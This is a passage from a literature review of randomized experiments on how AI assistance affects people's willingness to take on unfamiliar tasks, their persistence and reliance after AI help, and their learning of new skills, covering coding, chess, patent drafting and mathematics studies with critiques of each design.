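| Task | Never coded | Knew the basics | Competent coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 55 | 42 | 51 |
| Statistics | 31 | 17 | 16 |
| Prediction | 9 | 14 | 27 |

On coding and statistics, people who had never coded gained at least as much as anyone else. On prediction they gained the least, but both their gain of 9 points and the differences between the three groups could be due to chance, so this is only a hint. The coding task came with detailed instructions, and code that fails usually produces an error message. The prediction task was open-ended. Consultants had to decide what "predictable" should mean and pick a method, and Sack and colleagues note that ChatGPT tended to get the goal wrong if someone pasted in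 the whole task. Writing a persuasive article is similar to the prediction task in that no error message appears when the tone is wrong.

Distance from a person's own expertise may therefore matter mainly because it makes the AI's work harder to check. Similarly, in Quispe and Xu's model, an agent is worth using only if programmers can verify its work without too much effort. A novice using AI can get much further on a task where mistakes are obvious than on one where only an expert would notice them.

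Researchers who work across disciplines describe AI as most helpful where they know least. In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), 80 percent of participants were highly confident in their main field and only 27 percent in their second. A specialist in operations management found little new in what AI told her about her own subject, but felt she was learning about labour economics from it. Another participant used it to find the names of unfamiliar concepts in language processing, then looked them up. Seeking explanations in this way requires less judgment than producing finished work in a new field. These accounts are also participants' own impressions of how useful AI was. The IG technologists who added random marketing language also had AI's help, but graders assessed their work.

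Some of the variation is between users rather than between fields. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people study a technical subject on their own, some with a language model and some with traditional resources. The model raised performance on average. Skill in questioning the model and in filtering and verifying its answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of that skill gained little or even did worse. Anand and Idan did not assign this skill at random, so people who had it may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that knowing how to check answers can partly replace knowing the subject.

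### Older models, newer models

Both workplace experiments took place in 2024, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as models improve. Research has lagged behind the models. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much larger trial, but its participants used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

In that trial, 1,053 first-year economics and management students had 45 minutes to advise a university shop on selling more merchandise to former students. Those without AI or special training scored about 2.1 on a five-point scale, and access to ChatGPT added almost 0.9 points. Proposals from students with ChatGPT were also closer to those of three experts. Better organisation and more ideas explained only about half of the gain, so the substance of the advice seems to have improved too.

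Some students also received training in causal reasoning, meaning how to explain why a proposal would work and what would show it to be wrong. The training did not raise their scores, but it made their ideas more varied, and they kept using what they had learned when they had ChatGPT. This is mildly encouraging for anyone worried that people will stop thinking once AI can answer for them. One limit of the trial is that Asirvatham and colleagues randomised whole classes, and only 13 of them, so one unusual class could have shifted the results. Another is that they describe the problem as well defined and its concepts as well documented, which is where a language model should do best.

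Repeating the BCG experiment with a current coding agent would probably test something different. Wiles and colleagues wanted tasks that GPT-4 could not do alone, so that the consultant had to contribute. On the coding task, an agent that corrects its own errors would leave the consultant with less to do beyond describing the goal and checking the answer. Assisted scores would very likely rise, but consultants might learn less because they would see less of the work. It is harder to guess how much the need to check answers would still hold novices back, though records of non-programmers using agents give some evidence.

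### Choosing the harder task

None of these participants could pick an easier task. The BCG consultants had volunteered for a study of new skills, and the researchers then assigned their tasks and encouraged half of them to use ChatGPT. Completing a task under those conditions shows that a person can do it with AI, and perhaps that they will persist with it, but not that they would have chosen it.

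Their choice would also depend on how much they cared about the result and what else they could be doing. A consultant might write decent Python with ChatGPT and still never volunteer for data science again, while one of IG's technologists might be happy to write more articles at 22 minutes each, even if the articles were poor.

*Gender Differences in Seeking Challenges* describes an experiment, unrelated to AI, in which participants chose between an easy and a hard task after the researchers had measured their performance. Men chose the hard task about 50 percent more often than women, although both groups performed equally well and had similar beliefs about how they compared with others. When the researchers allowed a more flexible choice, high-performing women chose the hard task about as often as men. Flexibility helps people who dislike risk or are unsure of their ability. An AI assistant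 might help the same people by making a bad choice less damaging, though this is speculation.

There appear to be no published results yet from an experiment that gives some people AI and then records whether they choose harder or less familiar tasks. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It was measuring how much AI speeds up software developers and relied on them to submit tasks, some of which they would have to do without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held some tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI. AI therefore affects which tasks these developers are willing to do, but the result doesn't show whether it makes them more or less willing to take on unfamiliar ones. Some of the tasks may have been projects that only AI made feasible, and others may have been routine work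 that had become tedious to do by hand.

Starting a business is a real-world choice to take on unfamiliar work. According to the review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), Cao and Bhatia (2025) found that AI encouraged people to become entrepreneurs, and that the effect was especially strong among founders without management experience or advanced business education. This fits the empowerment hypothesis for people who have AI, but it doesn't show whether the founders could run their companies without it.

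Researchers have registered at least three experiments that measure choice directly. Park (2025), in *Generative AI and Task Choice*, planned to have about 250 people try a simple decoding task and a harder programming task without AI, and then choose one of them, with or without ChatGPT. Data collection was due to end in June 2025, but the registry lists no results. Park planned to count a choice as a "mismatch" if it did not match the person's unaided ability, but a weak programmer who picks the programming task may be choosing well when ChatGPT is available.

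In *Choosing Challenge*, Kuruvila, Serra-Garcia and Song (2025) plan to have about 100 business students and 800 to 1,100 laboratory participants choose between a basic task and a harder one, both with and without AI. They will vary the payment to find out how much extra money people require to choose the harder task. If people require less when AI is available, AI has made them more willing. Participants will get the task they chose only 75 percent of the time. Their performance on the task they tried to avoid will let the researchers separate the effect of the task from the kind of person who picks it. The experiment runs until the end of December 2026.

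In the third experiment, described in *AI Engagement, Belief Formation, and Human Capital Investment*, Nguyen, Pham and Nguyen (2026) plan to study 360 students in Hanoi who are about to choose between a standard semester-long course and a harder one. One group will practise with AI for 30 minutes, another will do the same and then receive the AI's estimate of their chance of passing, and a third will have no session. University records will show who enrols in the harder course and what grades they earn, so the researchers can distinguish students who rightly gained confidence from those whom the AI made overconfident.

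The trial may be too small to detect the effect it is designed to measure. Nguyen and colleagues aim to detect a rise in enrolment from 35 to 47 percent with 120 students in each group. By a standard calculation, detecting that rise reliably would take about 315 students per group at their chosen significance threshold, and groups of 120 would detect it less than 40 percent of the time. If they find no effect when the trial ends in January 2027, AI may still have changed students' willingness to enrol.

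## Experiments on persistence and reliance after AI help

Using AI on one problem could affect how long people keep trying alone on the next, and how readily they turn to AI again. Researchers can test this by giving AI help to a randomly chosen group, then removing it or making it optional. They have mostly used short tasks of familiar kinds, such as fractions, so the results are better evidence about persistence and reliance than about willingness to take on unfamiliar problems.

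### Losing the assistant after ten minutes

Liu and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults recruited online. Two used fraction problems, which began with single steps, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and became as hard as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). Some participants had an assistant, GPT-5, in a sidebar, while the others worked alone. After 11 or 12 problems the assistant was removed, and everyone worked on the same three final problems unaided. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. Participants answered five questions with or without the assistant and then three more unaided.

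While they had the assistant, people solved more problems and skipped fewer. The table shows what happened on the final three.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

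A skipped problem also counts as unsolved, so the gaps in skipping and solving overlap. In each experiment, extra skipping accounts for about half of the shortfall in solved problems, and wrong answers account for the rest. The October 2026 version of the paper reports the same figures as the April version and adds a check on whether unequal dropout could explain them.

### Who was left in each group

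The first fractions experiment has the largest gap but is the least trustworthy. Liu and colleagues removed anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, because such people might not know how to do fractions. But people with the assistant could meet that standard by copying its answers. The researchers removed 41 of the 163 people who worked alone (25 percent) but only 6 of the 191 who had AI (3 percent).

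This could account for the whole result. If the AI group had the same share of people who could not do fractions, about 42 of them remained among the 185 whom the researchers analysed. If those 42 solved none of the final problems, the other 143 must have solved about 74 percent, as many as the group that never had AI. If the 42 solved 30 percent, the others solved about 65 percent, and the gap is half as large as it first appeared.

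Liu and colleagues designed the second fractions experiment to fix this problem. Everyone took a three-question pretest before anyone had AI, and the researchers excluded those who got every question wrong. This and the attention check removed 41 people from each group. The people without AI also had a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, which disappeared before the final problems, so both groups saw their screen change.

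In this cleaner design, the gap in solved problems fell from 16 percentage points to 6, or one fewer problem solved for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was 3 points and could be due to chance, since the data fit anything from a 2-point fall to a 6-point rise. Liu and colleagues suggest that people used the assistant in such different ways that the average hid an effect. The reading experiment, which also had a pretest, found a clear increase in skipping. If we average the second and third experiments, giving more weight to the more precise one, AI raised skipping by about 4 points, with a margin of error of about 3. That effect is small but notable after so little exposure.

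However, the improved design introduced another difference between the groups. The instructions strongly encouraged people without AI to take their time and, in the fractions experiment, to use pen and paper. The AI group's instructions told them to feel free to ask for hints, answers or solutions. In the reading experiment, the sidebar for people without AI also gave tips, such as eliminating wrong options. The group without AI may have worked more carefully on the final problems partly because the researchers had asked them to.

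In the October version, Liu and colleagues checked whether unequal ability could explain the results. For the second fractions experiment, they kept only people who had solved all three pretest questions. Those who had used AI still solved fewer of the final problems, 78 percent against 85, and the difference in skipping was again small enough to be chance. For the reading experiment, they dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size, and both differences remained. Unequal ability therefore probably does not explain these results, but unequal encouragement still might, because the check does not address it.

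### What a skipped problem means

Liu and colleagues used skipping as their measure of persistence because wrong answers carried no penalty, so anyone who was stuck could still guess. In their view, skipping was therefore a deliberate decision not to engage, and it reflected motivation independently of ability.

One weakness in that reasoning is that someone who types a random fraction has also given up, but counts as having persisted. Skipping also seems to depend on ability. People who solved the whole pretest left 7 percent of the final problems unanswered in the AI group and 5 percent in the other group, compared with 10 and 7 percent among all participants.

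Participants earned a fixed $2.60 or $3.40 however many problems they solved. Glessmer (2026) argues in the blog post *Reading more AI stuff* that this rewarded speed and gave people little reason to think. She writes that she would not have felt motivated either after a dozen questions that required no thought. Both groups had the same pay, so it cannot explain the difference between them by itself. But when people gain almost nothing from solving a problem, they will skip it if it feels even slightly more laborious. That extra effort might not matter to an employee who needed the answer.

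Liu and colleagues also made the assistant unusually convenient by loading it with each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and receive the right one. The flyingpenguin blog post *Skinner's AI* compares this to conditioning, in which an experimenter delivers a reliable reward and then stops, and argues that the experiments measured a reaction to losing the assistant rather than a loss of capacity. The preloading makes little difference for fractions, which current assistants solve reliably anyway. It matters more when applying the results to work where AI is slow or often wrong, because people doing such work would have more practice at coping without a ready answer.

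The instructions mentioned that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but participants got no warning just before it was removed. A reaction to this abrupt withdrawal is still compatible with learned dependence, and AI services also fail without warning. The experiments suggest that such a reaction can begin quickly. They can't show whether it would have faded after more problems or by the next day, because participants had only three final problems and there was no later follow-up.

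Lack of practice may explain much of the gap in problems solved between people with and without AI. In both experiments, one of the three final fractions problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also been a practice problem. People without AI had worked on it themselves a few minutes earlier and seen the solution if they got it wrong. Many people with AI had just asked for the answer. They may have lost no ability and only missed a chance to refresh it.

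Another randomized experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), had people work on a business problem with or without AI and then answer questions about it unaided. Earlier AI use did not make anyone's answers detectably worse, and it modestly improved those of less educated participants. But people who had used AI could reuse what it had told them about the problem, whereas Liu and colleagues' final problems mostly required a new calculation.

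### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Results differed sharply depending on how people said they had used it.

| Group | People | Solved at the end | Change since pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | −10 points |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 points |
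| Had AI but did not use it | 37 | 89% | +11 points |
| Never had AI | 277 | 77% | +1 point |

The people who asked for answers skipped 13 percent of the final problems, compared with 5 percent for those who asked for hints and 7 percent for those who never had AI. This suggests that asking AI for answers makes people less persistent, but asking for hints does not. The groups had performed about equally well on the pretest, which makes it less likely that those who asked for answers were weaker at fractions to begin with.

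But people chose how to use the assistant, and the third row of the table shows how much that can matter. Those who had AI and ignored it worked under almost the same conditions as those who never had it, but solved 12 points more. AI they did not use can hardly have taught them fractions. They were probably more diligent or more interested, in ways that three easy questions could not detect. If the most diligent people avoided the assistant, the least diligent may have been the ones who asked it for answers. (The fall of 10 points among answer-seekers also doesn't show that they got worse, because the final problems were harder than the pretest.)

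*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern from two problem-solving studies. People who stayed mentally involved while AI helped them did better alone afterwards, but this design cannot establish that their involvement was the cause either. To test that, researchers need to set how much people rely on AI instead of letting them choose.

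### Charging for help

One way is to change its price. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order using five clues. Participants first worked alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, and then alone again. One group had no help in the middle period. The other two could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object, chosen at random. (The "AI" was a simulation that was always right.)

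Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents. Each request cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. Five requests revealed the whole order, so a complete solution cost half of a puzzle's value at the low price and nine-tenths at the high price.

People made an average of 6.7 requests for help at the low price and 3.3 at the high price. But Wu and colleagues analysed only 124 people, and 33 of the 82 who could buy help never did. They call the difference significant using a lenient one-sided test, which checks only whether cheaper help led to more requests. The difference would not be significant under the usual two-sided test.

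All three groups improved with practice. Between the first and last periods, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the high-price group and 1.32 in the low-price group. The gains would follow this order if cheap help displaced practice, but the evidence that they differ is again weak.

A clearer result is that people who had had cheap help were slower without it in the last period. They took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had had no help and 87 for people who had paid more for help. They placed just as many objects correctly, so they do not seem to have given up. Correct answers earned money in this period, which may be why the result differs from Liu and colleagues'. The help also came one piece at a time, so most people probably still had to reason. However, Wu and colleagues excluded 14 people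 who repeatedly left the screen, some of whom may have been losing interest in the puzzles.

Wu and colleagues also measured the share of time people spent on each puzzle before first asking for help. People who worked alone for one more of the 20 minutes were later about 1.5 percent more accurate and 2.5 percent faster. The number of requests for help was unrelated to how much people improved. These results are consistent with help doing the most harm when it replaces an attempt. But people chose when to ask, and the estimated benefit of working alone was only just distinguishable from zero.

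### Chess players who clicked anyway

Online participants have little reason to care whether they get better at fractions or puzzles. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani (2025) studied 216 chess club members who did want to improve and had trained for at least a year. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, notes that participants could earn bonuses of up to $150 and that about half were 18 or younger. They trained at home for 12 weeks alongside their usual coaching.

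*Research platform overview*, the researchers' description of their training app, says that everyone played against a chess engine matched to their level. At critical moments an alert told them that the position had a best move, without revealing it. After they moved, the app confirmed that they had found it or showed them what they had missed. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they pressed it.

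Poulidis's INSEAD Knowledge article *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players without a button for AI help improved by 64 percent, while players with it improved by 30 percent. The players with the button did better during training games but worse in tests without help. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap persisted weeks after the training ended. This is much stronger evidence of lasting harm than a three-question test given right after the help is removed.

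The players also relied on the button more over time, pressing it about 5 times per game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth, or once every three to four moves. One player told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on", and many said that the button made training feel less rewarding. When the researchers asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40 percent of this group chose to have no tips at all, which was the most popular answer.

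Poulidis and colleagues call this an "agency trap". The players could describe the harm, so ignorance of it can't fully explain why they pressed the button. Pressing it helped them immediately, while the harm came gradually, weeks later. The app's leaderboard, which ranked players partly on performance, may have given them another reason to press it.

Players with the button completed 24 percent fewer training games. This drop supports the dependence hypothesis even though the help was still available, because continuing to practise over 12 weeks is a more convincing sign of persistence than answering one more fractions problem. Playing fewer games may also explain part of the difference in learning. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24 percent fewer would have cut a 64 percent gain to about 49 percent. The further drop to 30 percent would mean that players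 also learned less from each game.

Asking for help did the most harm when the position was hard but within the player's reach, and made little difference when it was trivial or far too difficult. Someone facing an unfamiliar problem may therefore lose little learning by handing over work they had no chance of doing alone. They would risk more if they kept handing it over once they knew enough to try. The help button did less harm to players who had spent more hours on chess before the study, though it still harmed them. Being good at chess did not reduce the harm.

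Poulidis and colleagues conclude that letting learners control when they get help can hinder them. But the button that gave players this control also gave them the full answer, whereas the alerts only prompted them to look harder. A button that produced an extra alert might have hindered players much less. To separate the effects of control and full answers, the study would need another group that could request help without being shown the move.

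The study also cannot show that people would learn more without AI. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members who did not take part. Those members were not a randomly assigned control group and may have been less keen, but even players with unrestricted help did not appear worse off than those without the app.

### Turning to AI again

The chess players used more help as the weeks went by. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether using AI on one task makes people more likely to use it on the next, even when they hardly need it. The tasks took less than five minutes, and the easy versions included adding 27 and 56 and naming the colour that white and black make when mixed.

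In Yu and colleagues' first study, 498 people did four tasks each and could ask a chatbot for help. They used it on 38 percent of the easy versions. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose AI only 20 percent of the time. In the second study, people expected AI to save them an average of 56 seconds per task, but it saved about 7, which could be due to chance. On the easy versions, people were slower with AI, taking 70 seconds instead of 60, largely because they had to write or paste a prompt and then read the reply.

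Using AI on such tasks is a mild form of over-reliance. Yu and colleagues' third study, with 592 people, tested whether using AI makes people more likely to over-rely on it later. Four randomly assigned groups each did two tasks, either with AI or alone, and in either easy or difficult versions. A fifth group filled in a personality questionnaire instead. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI.

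People who had just used AI chose it for 44.5 percent of these tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had worked alone. The questionnaire group used it about as often as those who had worked alone, so the difference arose because using AI made people more likely to use it again, not because two tasks of working alone made them less likely to. Whether the earlier tasks had been easy or difficult made no clear difference.

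Using AI did not make people better at judging when it was worth using. Those who had used it were less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, even though people who chose AI for those tasks took about 7 seconds longer on average. Similarly, in the BCG experiment, using ChatGPT made consultants more confident in it even on questions it could not handle.

Some possible explanations for the carry-over are less worrying. Yu and colleagues mention inertia, in which people continue with whatever they were doing. Participants who had been told to use the chatbot may also have assumed that they were supposed to keep using it, and they already knew how it worked. The researchers counted any prompt as AI use, even one written out of curiosity or to check an answer. They measured people's choices within minutes, on tasks where a wrong choice wasted a few seconds. They did not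 test whether the effect occurs on difficult work or lasts until the next day.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people give up sooner after losing AI because instant answers make unaided work feel more laborious. In the third study, Yu and colleagues asked participants whether the easy tasks would take more mental effort alone than with AI. Earlier AI use made no clear difference to their answers, though it did change their beliefs about time. Two short tasks may be too little exposure to shift how effort feels, although Liu and colleagues' participants had only about ten minutes with their assistant.

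## Experiments on workers learning a new skill

Most adults have seen fractions before, so experiments with fractions show little about what people learn from unfamiliar work. Three randomized trials from 2026 are more relevant. In each, adults did professional work with or without AI, then were tested on something related without it. AI users did worse on the later test than non-users in a trial with programmers, but did as well or better in trials with patent lawyers and with adults in Argentina.

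### Programmers learning Trio

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio. Trio is a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a server. Shen and Tamkin are mainly concerned with junior workers, but more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years. They were beginners only at Trio, much as our Python programmer is a beginner at Rust, although Trio is much closer to what they already knew.

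Participants had up to 35 minutes in total to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to both tasks. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

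The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) With 26 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.54 standard deviations, so the true effect could be anything from slight to very large. The group without AI may also have known slightly more at the start, since six of them got full marks on a short test of asynchronous programming before the experiment, compared with three in the AI group.

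AI saved so little time on average that the difference could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time. AI may therefore have helped some people finish unfamiliar work.

In a pilot with 20 people, the time saving and the loss of learning were both larger than in the main experiment, and the loss of learning was 1.7 standard deviations. The people without AI had struggled with Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main experiment. In two earlier pilots, between a quarter and about a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. They seem to have been reluctant to work without it, like the developers who held tasks back from METR, though they were paid online participants with little at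 stake.

### Learning from errors

The gap between the groups was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had to fix more errors of their own. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median AI user. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without any errors, 10 had AI.

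Some errors were simple typing mistakes, but fixing others could help people learn how Trio works. For example, calling an asynchronous function without the keyword "await" creates the function's task but never runs it, and Python gives a warning. To fix this, a programmer has to understand that the code must mark where to wait for a result. AI users who received working code rarely saw such warnings.

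This explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin did not control how many errors people encountered, and they did not plan the comparison of question types in advance. Solving errors also seems to matter more than encountering them, because the people who repeatedly had the assistant check or fix their code encountered errors too, and they got the lowest quiz scores.

### Six ways of using the assistant

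Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
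| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people who mainly delegated averaged 33 percent, and the 12 who asked for explanations averaged 69 percent, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference could come from who chose each pattern rather than from the pattern itself. Shen and Tamkin come close to claiming that asking for explanations protects learning when they say that the explanation-seeking patterns "preserve learning outcomes".

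A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The effect size implies that scores had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. If scores followed a bell curve, the better half of the people without AI would have averaged about 85 percent and the weaker half about 49. Suppose the people in the AI group who would have scored in the better half without AI all asked for explanations, and the rest all delegated. The average for those who asked for explanations would then have fallen from 85 to 69, and the average for those who delegated from 49 to 33. Both would have lost 16 points, so how they used the assistant would have made no difference.

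Self-selection surely does not explain the whole difference in scores, so asking for explanations probably helped. The experiment cannot show how much, and the best score in the table comes from only two people. It suggests that keeping busy is not enough to learn the skill, because people who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

Shen did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and Tamkin works there. The result does not favour the company's products. Shen and Tamkin did not test coding agents, but they expect them to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their experiment did, because people using agents need to do even less themselves. For instance, some participants reread the instructions while deciding what to ask the assistant, and an agent would give them less reason to do so.

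### Patent lawyers after three months

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. They gave an AI drafting tool to 90 lawyers chosen at random, while the other 43 worked without generative AI. According to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), the tool could rewrite selected sentences, insert new ones, search a document for inconsistencies and give feedback from the point of view of an editor, an expert or a reader.

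After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent application from an inventor's notes. Those with AI could use it both times. At the end, everyone also had to work without AI to correct a flawed draft and comment on its strengths and weaknesses. Words like "must" or "essential" are a common fault in patent applications because they can needlessly narrow what the patent protects. Lawyers from a separate firm graded the work without knowing who had AI.

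AI improved the drafts by 0.34 standard deviations at first and 0.38 at the end, and lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained the most. On the unaided correction task, AI users scored 0.32 standard deviations higher overall, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter. This advantage came from the senior lawyers, who gained 0.45. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, though they had more strong results and more weak ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, quotes Autor as calling AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer".

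That contrast rests on very few people. Of the 91 lawyers who did the correction task, only 24 were junior, and only 7 of those had worked without AI. Without the paper's statistical adjustments, the margin of error for junior lawyers is roughly

1.96 × √(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.88

standard deviations. Junior lawyers could have gained as much as senior ones, or lost as much. The margin for senior lawyers is about 0.51 by the same calculation, so their gain is uncertain too, although adjusting for differences between firms may have made the real estimate more precise. Dropout is less of a worry, since about a third of each group failed to finish.

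It is also unclear what the senior lawyers got better at. AI had been helping them write documents, but the unaided task was to correct one. The flawed draft was written by AI, and the lawyers had probably spent three months checking AI-written text, so they may have learned to recognise the faults AI tends to produce. That is a useful skill but a narrower one than legal judgment. Autor and colleagues did not test whether the lawyers could still draft as well alone, so even the senior lawyers may have lost some skill at drafting.

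The trial was smaller than planned. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor (2025) registered a design with up to 350 participants and a correction task in both rounds. A correction task in the first round would have shown how much each lawyer improved. Google made the tool, ran and paid for the experiment, and employs six of the seven authors. The law firms also draft patents for Google.

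### Remembering what AI found

In the much larger trial in Argentina, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*). Each received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem and had to study several sources of information, then write a reply diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. Some had an assistant running GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, without AI, everyone had to explain the root cause of the problem and answer questions about the material.

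With AI, people who had completed less than half of a degree after school improved by 1.24 standard deviations, and more educated people improved by 0.83. This cut the gap between the two groups from 0.55 to 0.14. On the unaided questions, less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 higher than those who had not. For more educated people, the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

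If the two scores are comparable, less educated people kept about a seventh of their gain. But they may only have remembered the AI's diagnosis, and Cruces and colleagues do not present the follow-up as a general test of skill.

People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good emails even when they made little effort, but they did much better on the unaided questions only if they had worked hard on the task. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study showed a similar pattern, and selection could explain this one too.

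A writing experiment provides better evidence that people can gain a skill from AI. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave people a tutorial on professional writing and had them practise with or without an AI writing tool. They found that AI can improve writing skill even though it reduces effort. One possible reason is that a good AI draft gives learners an example to imitate. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* also discusses a trial in which law students who used AI early in their work later did better without it.

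### Why the trials disagree

The three main trials differed in almost every respect that might affect learning.

| | Programmers | Patent lawyers | Argentine adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge beforehand | Python but not Trio | Trained in patent work | No special knowledge needed |
| Work with AI | Two coding tasks in up to 35 minutes | Patent drafting over three months | One business email in about 20 minutes |
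| Type of help | Chat assistant | Drafting and feedback tool | Chat assistant |
| Unaided test | Quiz on Trio | Correcting a flawed draft | Questions about the same problem |
| Delay before the test | None | Little or none | None |
| Effect of AI, in standard deviations | −0.74 | +0.45 for senior lawyers, about 0 for junior ones | +0.17 for less educated people, unclear for others |

All three results fit the idea that people get better at the tasks they still do themselves when they use AI. Programmers who received working code had no errors to find and did worst on questions about finding errors. Lawyers with a drafting tool still had to review its text, and they were tested on reviewing. The Argentine participants had to read a diagnosis before sending it and then had to recall it. If this idea is right, the senior lawyers would do less well on an unaided drafting task, and the programmers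 might have learned more about debugging from an assistant whose code often failed.

Prior knowledge could also explain some of the difference. A senior lawyer can tell a good suggestion from a bad one and learn from both, while a beginner may accept either. The programmers were new to Trio, and the BCG consultants, who retained nothing extra from their work with ChatGPT, were mostly beginners at coding. In the Argentine study, less educated people kept more of their gain, which is evidence against this explanation, but the follow-up hardly tested skill.

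The programmers without AI scored higher on average than those with it at every level of coding experience, including seven years or more. So if prior knowledge helps people learn from AI, it probably has to be knowledge of the particular skill, which someone facing an unfamiliar problem lacks.

The participants' reasons to learn also differed. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid each of them $150. In Argentina, people knew their pay depended partly on the follow-up questions, so they had a reason to understand the AI's answer as well as send it. In Contractor and Reyes's model, people who delegate keep making an effort only if they value the knowledge itself. A programmer who expected to use Trio at work for the next year might have asked for more explanations than one who would never see it again.

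The effect of the type of help is harder to separate from that of the other differences. The lawyers could use their tool to get comments on their own writing, which is closer to asking for an explanation than having a chatbot write the code is. But the Argentine participants also had a chatbot that could do most of the work for them, and they did not do worse afterwards.

Differences in the delay before testing cannot explain why the results disagree, because all three trials tested people almost immediately. The lawyers' test came three months after they first received AI, but they still had the tool and completed both their final AI-assisted draft and the unaided task within a single four-hour limit. The programmers might have caught up after a week of using Trio, and the lawyers' advantage might have faded after a month without AI. To find out, researchers would have to test people again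 later, as Contractor and Reyes did with their students after a week.

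## Experiments on students learning new material

Schools and colleges regularly test students without AI, so they are a good place to measure what people retain after studying with it. The results are mixed. Students at a Turkish high school who practised with a plain chatbot did worse in the exam that followed, while American undergraduates who could use one to study an unfamiliar topic did better.

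### Mathematics practice in Turkey

The Turkish result comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025), a study of nearly a thousand students. Two of the researchers also ran the chess study. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 and attended four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session they solved practice problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without any help.

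The researchers randomly assigned students to practice with a plain GPT-4 chat interface, with GPT Tutor, or without AI. GPT Tutor ran on the same model but had instructions, written with teachers, to give hints and withhold solutions.

Practice grades were 48 percent higher with plain GPT-4 than without AI, and 127 percent higher with GPT Tutor. In the exam, students who had practised with plain GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those without AI.

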